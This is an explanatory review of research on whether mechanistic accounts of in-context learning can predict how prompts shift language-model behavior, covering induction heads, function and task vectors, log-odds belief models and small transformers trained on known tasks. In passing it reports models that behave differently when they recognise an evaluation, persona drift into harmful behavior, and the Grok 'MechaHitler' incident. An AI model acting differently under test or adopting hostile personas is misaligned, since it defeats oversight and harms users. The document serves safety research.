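# Can mechanistic accounts of in-context learning predict how a context will change a model's behavior?

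## What it means to predict how a context will change a model

In-context learning occurs when material in a language model's prompt changes the model's outputs without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. This material can include instructions, documents, earlier turns of a chat, and worked examples. The same model can translate or do arithmetic, depending on the prompt. Researchers noticed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-2 and began studying it seriously with GPT-3 in 2020, mostly as a useful skill. It is also a safety problem, because a prompt can change behavior that developers want to keep fixed, such as refusing to help with a crime.

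### How a prompt reaches the answer

Take a prompt of three lines:

```
Review: A warm and very funny film. Label: NEG
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Label: POS
Review: The best acting of the year. Label:
```

POS and NEG normally stand for positive and negative, but the two finished lines swap them. A language model first splits such a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After the last colon, the two tokens to compare are POS, which fits the usual meaning, and NEG, which fits the examples. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such next-token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Predicting the effect of a context therefore means predicting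 how it changes these probabilities, since a single sampled answer could be either label.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass results to one another by adding to it and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token, and the scores into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, depend on the text.

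Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the final colon, each head gives every position up to that point a weight, gathers information mostly from the positions with high weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the colon. One head might collect the two earlier labels, and another might pick up the word "best". The remaining blocks of a layer work on one position at a time. Without attention heads, a transformer could only predict what usually follows a colon. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but nothing that depends on an earlier sentence. The two labeled reviews can therefore affect the answer only through attention heads.

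Each labeled review is a shot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, "few-shot" meant as many examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. Prompts have since grown, and "many-shot" now covers anything from dozens of examples to thousands. One way to measure in-context learning is to count correct answers after a given number of shots. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use a broader measure based on loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They subtract the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. A more negative result means the model has gained more from the text in between. This measures a general ability to use context. They concede that it doesn't isolate particular behaviors, and those are usually what matter for safety.

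### A harmless shift and a worrying one

A context-driven behavior shift is a change that the context causes in what a model tends to do, including its answers, persona and compliance. Swapping the labels on the examples in a prompt produces a harmless shift. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per category with every label swapped. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows its examples gets a low score. The average score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores hardly changed. In another version, the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection to film reviews, and the larger models could still work out from the examples what each label meant.

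Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the swap on smaller open models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, labeled 92.5% of one set of reviews correctly after eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4% after eight with swapped labels. Krishna Kumar takes this as evidence that small models cannot learn the reversed rule. The average doesn't settle that, because a model that guesses at random on every review scores about 50%, and so does one that consistently reverses half of them. The tests also stop at eight examples, while accuracy is still falling, so they don't show what it would be at fifty.

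The worrying shift has the same form. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fill a prompt with questions of the type "is this something you would say?", each about a statement such as one on doing whatever it takes to get one's way. The answers already in the prompt are those of a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic character. Then comes a new statement, and the experimenters read off the probabilities of Yes and No. For half of the statements the character's answer is Yes and for half it is No, so a model cannot match the persona merely by agreeing with everything. The prompts run up to 128 examples. (The same experimenters also test swapped labels, on sentences from financial news with three categories.)

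Hostile personas have also appeared outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a few outdated lines of instruction that were live for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. With those lines in place, extremist posts earlier in a thread led Grok to write similar replies. xAI blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation, and not the underlying model, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If the company's diagnosis is right, Grok's behavior changed without any change to the model's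 weights.

A model can start behaving badly even when nobody gives it a bad example. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use the term "persona drift" for cases in which a model slips out of its usual assistant character into harmful or bizarre behavior, often when the user is emotionally vulnerable or presses the model to reflect on its own workings.

### What testing before release leaves out

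Developers test models before release, but they can't test every context that might shift a model's behavior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, and real contexts run to many thousands of tokens. Testers have to sample, and samples miss rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once users send billions of requests.

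Testers also cannot assume that similar contexts have similar effects. The same harmful text can change a model's answers a great deal or hardly at all depending on how the prompt presents it, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, find that the difference varies from model to model. A test is itself a context, and some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an OECD article on that safety report, says that current evaluations often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. Olsson and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that in-context learning makes a model's behavior after a long context harder to anticipate.

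Prediction is useful for contexts that nobody has run, such as a conversation ten times longer than any in the test set, or all prompts of a certain kind. For a single known prompt, no theory is needed because running the model gives the exact probabilities.

### Evidence on the log-odds scale

Much of the work on such predictions treats the examples in a prompt as evidence, and the effect of evidence is easiest to calculate using odds. A behavior with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose each example triples the odds. Three examples multiply them by 27, which gives odds of 27 to 99, or a probability of 27/126, about 21%.

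The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds, so each tripling of the odds adds 1.10 in natural logarithms.

| Examples | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | −3.50 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | −2.40 | 8% |
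| 3 | 27 to 99 | −1.30 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 2.00 | 88% |

The log-odds rise in equal steps, while the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The first example adds two percentage points and the fifth adds 26. Five is also the transition point here, the number of examples at which the behavior becomes more likely than not. Someone who stopped testing after two examples would have seen a probability of 8% and might have considered it unimportant, although the process doesn't change between the second example and the fifth.

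Bigelow and colleagues put the same bookkeeping in general form. Let c be the behavior of interest (a persona, for instance), c′ everything else, and x the context. Then

log-odds of c given x = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term is the prior, which measures how far the model leans toward the behavior before it has any examples. The second term compares how well the context fits c with how well it fits the alternative. In the table, the prior is −4.60 and each example adds 1.10. Real examples may add unequal amounts. For instance, a tenth example of the same thing may add less than the first.

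### Three levels of account

The factor of three in the table is an assumption. For a real model, that number needs a source, and the source differs between accounts of in-context learning.

A prediction can come from behavior alone. An experimenter plots the probability of the behavior against the number of examples (a shot-count curve), picks a formula, often one with a power law in it, and adjusts the constants until the formula matches the measurements. This requires no access to the model's internals and no theory of how they work. But the constants describe one model on one task, and the fit gives no reason to expect them to hold for other models or tasks.

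A theory of what the model infers instead treats the model as working out, from the evidence so far, what sort of text it is in. It derives the size of each update from how probable the examples would be under rival hypotheses. This kind of explanation is well established in cognitive science. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, whose computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. Researchers can make successful forecasts at this level without examining the model's internals. For example, because training rewards predicting likely text, a model should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where its frequency shouldn't matter. When experimenters asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of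 the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29. The weakness of this approach is that an actual network may depart from the ideal solution. Ku and colleagues regard these departures as useful because they show which behavior needs explaining at another level.

The last kind of account describes which attention heads move which information, what they add to the residual stream, and how later layers use it. In such an account, the size of an update would follow from the weights and activations. Proposed components include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote what followed it, and function vectors, which make a model perform a task when experimenters insert them into its activations. Only this kind of account is mechanistic in the strict sense, and experimenters can test its claims by intervening on the model. For example, if a certain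 head carries the swapped labels to the final colon, switching it off should restore the ordinary labels.

These levels do not line up neatly with Marr's. His implementation level corresponds to the parts, but his algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and procedures that approximate the ideal solution, falls between the parts and the theory of inference. A bare curve fits none of his levels. Published work mixes the levels. Bigelow and colleagues describe their result as a common Bayesian "mechanism". The shape of their formula comes from a theory of inference and an assumption about how activations represent concepts, while its four constants come from measured behavior. Strictly speaking, the result is a hybrid, and it does not describe the circuit that does the updating.

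### From fit to bound

Claims to have predicted something also differ in how much they risk being wrong. The swapped reviews can illustrate how to rank them, roughly, by that risk. Suppose an experimenter has measured one model with 1, 4, 16 and 64 swapped examples.

- Fit: a formula reproduces the four measurements.
- Interpolation: the formula gives the right value at 32 examples, which played no part in the fitting.
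- Extrapolation: it gives the right value at 500, far beyond the longest context measured.
- Transfer: it gives the right values for a different model, without fresh measurements to reset its constants.
- Bound: an argument establishes that no context of a given kind can push the probability of the swapped label above some ceiling.

A fit only describes existing data. Interpolation, extrapolation and transfer are forecasts, which predict results that nobody has seen yet, or at least that were not used to fit the formula. Many published scores don't clearly separate fits from forecasts. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, vary both the number of examples and the strength of activation steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations to push behavior in one direction). They hold back some steering strengths, predict behavior at those from the rest, and refit the constants for each model.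 This mostly tests interpolation and does not test transfer. Extrapolation can also involve quantities other than context length. Jones and colleagues use a modest number of queries to forecast what will happen across up to a thousand times as many.

A bound is a different kind of claim from a forecast. It ranks highest because a developer who knew that a behavior's probability could not exceed one in a million would not need a forecast for each context. But a bound can be true and still useless, like a ceiling of 100%, which holds for every behavior of every model.

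Mechanistic knowledge is appealing on the upper rungs because someone who knows which parts of a model produce a curve might see that they saturate at a certain length, or that another model has the same parts. The curve alone doesn't show where it will stop holding. It is just as possible that a faithful description of the parts would be so intricate that the only way to get a number out of it is to run the model. In the example of the three reviews, the question is whether someone who understands the model's heads and vectors can predict the probability of NEG after 500 swapped examples, or an upper limit on it, before anyone runs the prompt. The question is also whether their prediction would be any better than that of someone who has only the curve from the first 64 examples.

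## Experiments that switch attention heads off or transplant their outputs

Researchers test mechanistic accounts with two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, they switch a head off, often by replacing its output with the average output over many texts, and measure what the model can no longer do. In a transplant, or patching, they record activations while the model processes one text and insert them while it processes another. An experimenter who understands the heads should be able to predict which ablations will impair the model and which transplants will have the intended effect.

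### The induction circuit

The best understood mechanism of in-context learning is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the pair raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, if each word is one token, the pair raises the probability of "Brill" after "Ada Brill opened the door. Ada".

To distribute its attention, a head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to it. Positions whose keys match the query well get high weights. The circuit then works in four steps:

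1. At "Brill", a head in an early layer attends one position back and adds a record of the preceding token, "Ada", to the residual stream. This is the previous-token head.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches any key recording "Ada" as the preceding token. This is the induction head.
3. "Brill" has such a key, so the induction head attends to it and copies its identity into the residual stream at the second "Ada".
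4. The end of the network turns that information into a higher score for "Brill".

The circuit needs two layers because an attention head compares only the information stored at two positions, and the position of "Brill" holds no information about the token before it until the previous-token head has run. The rule works for any A and B, including a surname that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads using a repeated sequence of random tokens, where only copying can help predict the next token.

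In the film-review example, "Label:" occurs twice before the final line, followed once by NEG and once by POS, so a head that matches only the text promotes both. To choose NEG, the head has to match the last review with the earlier one that was also favorable. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models match similar content instead of identical tokens. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found a head that copies random sequences and, in a synthetic labeling task, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

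### The case made in 2022

They also proposed that induction heads, including the fuzzy ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gain jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A gain of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the actual next token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot contain the circuit, never gained much.

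Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to test whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning or just appear at the same time. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it, which replaces the previous-token head without needing an extra layer. If induction heads drive the gain, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it earlier, and both happened. This is a prediction from a mechanism, but it concerns when an ability appears in training, not how a given prompt will affect the model.

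The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations, but only for small models. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of the gain from context. For small models that also had MLPs, the blocks that work on one position at a time, the paper treats the evidence that induction heads provide most of the gain as only suggestive. It reports no ablations for full-scale models, because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than model size, so its thesis rests mainly on correlation there.

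The circuit also explains a specific error. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Once induction heads have formed, models predict that "Potter" worse than before. Someone who knew the circuit could have predicted the direction of this change, though not its size.

### Vectors that carry a task

In late 2023 two groups showed that a single vector can stand in for a prompt's examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from the outputs of attention heads. For a task such as giving antonyms, they proceed as follows:

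1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples ("hot: cold, fast: slow, good:") and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show a rule.
3. Run the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how far the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Do this for every head over many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 10 heads out of 448.
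5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task at hand. The sum is the function vector.

Todd and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks with no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages count only queries that the model gets right when it has ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of GPT-J's completions that were antonyms from 0.3% to 67.7%. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, from which Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a procedure in the layers above and does not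 contain the answer.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, transplant the whole residual stream at one position instead of the outputs of selected heads. They give the model "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, and record the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they give it only "Corn →" and replace the vector at that arrow with the recorded one. Across 18 tasks and models of up to 30 billion weights, models with the transplanted vector kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached 10–20% of that accuracy.

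If the examples act through one vector, forecasting becomes a smaller problem, because one would need only to predict the vector from the examples and then the behavior from the vector. Hendel and colleagues do neither, and they say they cannot explain how the model forms or uses the vector. Their tasks are also simple, with one-token answers.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

By 2024 the literature had two explanations of in-context learning, one based on induction heads and the other on function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences, and a function-vector score, based on the replacement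 test of Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on each score do not overlap at all in seven models, and overlap by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated, and the top function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation could confound an ablation study, because removing the best induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. In the plain version, they removed between 1% and 20% of heads in order of score. In the version "with exclusion", they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average across the task data and tested the models on prompts with ten examples.

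In the plain version, removing either kind of head hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it most. With exclusion, in models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two kinds widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, they mattered about equally, so results from the small models used in earlier research did not generalize well to larger ones.

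The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Yin and Steinhardt also computed the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads changed the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore be true for the loss difference but not for few-shot tasks. Few-shot accuracy is probably closer to a shift in persona or compliance, although none of the test tasks involved a persona or a refusal.

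In snapshots from the training of the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training, which then decline. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do.

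Yin and Steinhardt picked the function-vector heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage from ablating them on 19 others, so the score can predict which heads will matter on new tasks in the same model. It doesn't predict how much ablation will harm a different model, so one still has to run the ablation to find out. Function-vector scores show no clear trend with model size and are very low in Llama 2, while the gap in damage grows with size.

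### Rules about roles instead of words

Olsson and colleagues expected the heads that copy literally to do fuzzy matching too. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something similar to fuzzy matching, but in different heads. They prompted Llama 3 70B with triples of random words that followed one of two rules. Under ABA, the third word repeats the first, so after "lamp river lamp", "stone cloud stone" and "brick glove", the right continuation is "brick". Under ABB, the third word repeats the second, so it would be "glove". After two examples, the model was right 95% of the time, and it could not rely on associations from training because the words were arbitrary.

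Their account has three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the last word of each triple attend to the earlier word that it repeats, and record whether that word plays role A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the sequence of roles, much as an ordinary induction head continues a sequence of words. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has the predicted role in the unfinished triple. Yang and colleagues tested this by moving activations from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, with the same word at the end of each finished triple. If the heads carry roles, the model should switch to the ABB answer, and the outputs of a small set of heads in the expected layers did push it toward that answer. When they ablated the top-scoring heads of any stage, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to ablate almost all of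 the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

Heads' symbolic induction scores correlate strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82) but only weakly with their literal induction scores (0.13). This fits Yin and Steinhardt's results and suggests that function-vector heads perform symbolic induction, at least in this task. However, the evidence comes from one model and two very simple rules, and the heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular words.

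### Heads that corpus averages miss

All these studies find the important heads by intervening on a chosen task. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead start from ordinary text in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. For each head, they average how much one token type, such as a colon, attends to each other type over about two million tokens of web text. They call this table of averages a mean field. For a new prompt, they rescale the averages to the tokens present and compute what the head would output if its attention followed them. They then measure how far the real output z differs in direction from this expected output ẑ, as 1 − cos(z, ẑ).

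The expectation ignores word order, so it should fail where the model uses the context to work something out. To check this, Adler and colleagues replaced the attention of every head with its expected form. In GPT-2 this raised the loss by 9.9 nats on few-shot prompts and by 9.2 on repeated random sequences, but by only 2.4 on natural text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, a similar replacement raised the loss by almost nothing. The increase started to grow at around step 128, shortly before induction heads formed.

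Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far each one's average behavior departs from the expectation. Previous-token heads rank near the bottom because they do the same thing everywhere. The top twenty include three induction heads and five "name movers", which copy a person's name to the position where the model uses it. The two halves of the induction circuit are therefore at opposite ends of the ranking. Adler and colleagues suggest that early heads generally tag every position by a fixed rule and that later heads use those tags as the context requires. This is discouraging for forecasting because averages over ordinary text capture the tagging but miss the step that applies the examples. A high rank also doesn't prove that a head contributes to in-context learning, since five of the top twenty only move information about position. The measure separates few-shot prompts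 from random text, but it doesn't rank individual prompts within a class.

### When a transplanted vector fails

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest forecast of when inserting a task vector will fail. They conjecture that an inserted vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example can teach only a rule of the form output = W × input, where W is a rank-one matrix, so every output is a multiple of one fixed vector. A two-way task, such as switching the case of a letter, maps "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". If W sends x to y and y to x, both are multiples of the fixed vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice returns x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. The inserted vector should therefore fail on two-way tasks unless each item maps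 to itself or its negative.

The test used Llama 7B, an early Meta model, with ten examples per prompt. The vector was right 91% of the time when changing case in one direction and 99% in the other. On the two-way task, real examples scored 100% and the vector 55%. The vector usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. It did better on the predicted exceptions, scoring 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, where real examples scored 83%. Other two-way tasks are weaker evidence. With English and French, for instance, even real examples scored only 54%. Taken literally, the argument would also rule out one-way capitalization, since a rank-one rule cannot map 26 letters to 26 different capitals, yet the vector does this well. Still, the theory predicted failures that nobody had reported, in a model very different from the simplified one.

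No such theory covers most of the other failures. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) scores the success of function vectors by model and task. For capitalizing a word, the score is 1.00 in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and 0.06 in a base version of Mistral. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors did not work at all on Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar exception in Pythia 2.8B, which they tentatively attribute to its small attention heads.

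Success also depends on how the experimenter chooses the heads. Adler and colleagues extracted vectors from Gemma 2 2B twice, once from ten heads chosen by the replacement test and once from the ten that depart most from their mean field on the task. The two sets shared only two or three heads. The table gives the share of correct answers after Adler and colleagues inserted each set's summed outputs into prompts without examples.

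| Task | Heads chosen by replacement test | Heads chosen by departure from mean field |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Neither method is better on every task, and neither offers a way to tell beforehand which tasks it will suit. On GPT-J the two methods choose more of the same heads and do equally well. In GPT-2, a vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. An insertion may therefore fail as much because of how the vector was extracted as because of the model. If two largely different sets of heads can both produce antonyms, then a successful insertion shows that a vector is enough to trigger the task, but doesn't show whether the model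 relies on those heads when it reads real examples.

### The number of examples and the pull of training

None of this yet involves a count. Todd and colleagues used ten examples in most prompts, and Yin and Steinhardt always did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, come nearest to an account of how the count matters. They extract a separate function vector for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. Then they approximate the vector of the full prompt as

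v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

with one weight for each position in the prompt. With 3, 5 and 10 examples in Gemma 2 2B, the sum points almost the same way as the real vector (an average cosine of at least 0.925). Inserting the sum also recovers most of the accuracy. A smaller check on two tasks gave similar results at 20 examples.

The weight each example gets depends on what it reveals about the task. The pair "put, put" fits both the past tense and plain copying, while "go, went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous pairs for every clear one. In one past-tense test, the clear pairs got 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples when the researchers blocked attention between examples, and 61% when they restored it. Someone who knows this can predict which examples in a prompt will count most.

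The formula doesn't predict how many examples it takes to change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues fit its weights by regression on finished prompts, and they leave open how later layers turn the vector into behavior. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that accuracy levels off because extra examples become redundant once the vector is strong.

A head's attention weights sum to one, so more attention to the examples means less to the rest of the prompt. As a rough illustration, suppose the rest of the prompt draws as much attention as five examples. One example then gets a sixth of the total, five get half, 20 get 80% and 100 get 95%. On these assumptions the examples' contribution levels off, whereas the log-odds in the earlier table rose by the same amount each time. Forecasting the transition point would require the real ratio between attention to the rest of the prompt and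 attention to one example, for each important head, and a rule that converts the vector into log-odds. None of these studies measures both. Bigelow and colleagues connect vectors and example counts for personas, but they fit the constants to behavior.

These experiments come close to testing how a model handles examples that conflict with its training, but none of them does so directly. Hendel and colleagues gave models examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for a capital letter, the model followed the vector 77% of the time. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector raises GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with shuffled answers from 39.1% to 90.8%. In both cases a vector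 from good examples overrides the examples in the prompt. Neither experiment sets the examples against a habit from training, as the swapped film labels do, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues excludes such a habit by design because it uses random words.

The two lines of research suggest removing function-vector heads from a large model to test whether they encode the label swap. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow swapped labels more readily, and Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads as models grow, though their largest model has only 7 billion weights. If those heads encode the swap, removing them should change the model's answer to the third review from NEG back to POS. If they encode only the general task of labeling reviews, the model should no longer be able to do the task at all.

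## Small transformers trained on tasks whose best solution is known

Nobody can calculate the ideal continuation of the film-review prompt, because it depends on what the model's training text contained. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on data they generate from a known rule, which lets them compute the best possible prediction for every context and compare it with the model's. Some experiments use data as simple as coin flips, and others use hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state produces each token.

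### Two ideal predictors for a coin

Suppose a model is trained only on sequences of coin flips, and each sequence comes from one of two equally common coins. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The trained model then receives a context of three heads and one tail.

A memorizing predictor assigns probability only to the two coins from training. The 0.8 coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin, which gives it a probability of 0.94. The predicted probability of heads is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

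A generalizing predictor assumes that every coin bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). The best prediction for the probability of heads is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which after three heads in four flips is 4/6, or 0.67. With K possible outcomes instead of two, the predicted probability of each outcome is (count + 1) / (draws + K).

| Context | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
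|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 100 heads | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Both predictors apply Bayes' rule to the context, but they start from different priors. Each head raises the memorizing predictor's log-odds for the 0.8 coin by 1.39, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. Its predicted probability of heads can never exceed 0.8, however many heads the context contains, while the generalizing predictor's can. Forecasting how a very long context will affect a model therefore requires knowing which predictor the model resembles.

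### When a model memorizes and when it generalizes

On the training coins, the memorizing predictor is better, so it is odd that training should ever produce the other one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to explain this. They trained small transformers in three settings:

- Balls and urns: each urn holds several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the model predicts the next draw. This is the coin example with more outcomes.
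- Linear regression: each task is a hidden set of coefficients, and the model predicts an output from earlier pairs of inputs and noisy outputs.
- Classification: the context contains noisy items with one of two labels, and the model labels a new item that is a variant of one of them.

In each setting, they drew a limited number of tasks from a broad distribution and trained only on those. They varied this number, which they call the task diversity, from 4 to 4,096. Both ideal predictors have exact formulas in all three settings. In regression, for example, the memorizing predictor weights the coefficient sets from training by how well each fits the context, while the generalizing predictor estimates new coefficients from the context with ridge regression, a standard method. In classification, the memorizing predictor looks up the new item among the stored ones without using the context.

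With few training tasks, the models' predictions came close to the memorizing predictor's, and with many tasks, to the generalizing predictor's. At intermediate diversity, models first generalized and later memorized, a reversal known as transience. Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these cases as a mixture:

prediction = w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction.

The weight w is the probability that an idealized learner would give to memorizing after seeing the training data. If w were 0.5, the prediction after three heads and one tail would be 0.72. The weight depends on the number of training steps N:

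log [w / (1 − w)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (a^β − b^β).

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The complexities a and b are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs for the memorizing and generalizing predictors, respectively. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the experimenters compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard tools and took the smallest result. A memorizing program has to list every urn, so a grows with task diversity.

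The formula describes a trade-off between loss and complexity. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favors the simpler, generalizing predictor. The loss term counts for more as training continues, so the formula eventually favors the predictor with the lower loss. When there are many tasks, this shift can take more training than the model gets in practice.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants (α, β and γ) to the models' predictions, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and holding out the rest. They did this separately for each of 72 combinations of setting, context length, task dimension and network width. On average, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions. Its mean agreement with the models was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. These averages appear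 to include the conditions used in the fit. The held-out conditions come from the same grid, so success on them is mostly interpolation. Because the constants were refitted for each combination, the test also provides little evidence about transfer between combinations.

A harder test was to predict how long a model takes to switch from generalizing to memorizing. The formula implies that this time grows more than proportionally with task diversity, and in the urn setting it did. To observe the switch at high diversity, the experimenters had to train for up to 10 million steps instead of the usual 100,000 and gradually lower the learning rate. The last two measured times departed from the prediction because the models moved toward memorizing more slowly than it implied. With a constant learning rate, models leveled off before they memorized fully, which the theory also doesn't predict.

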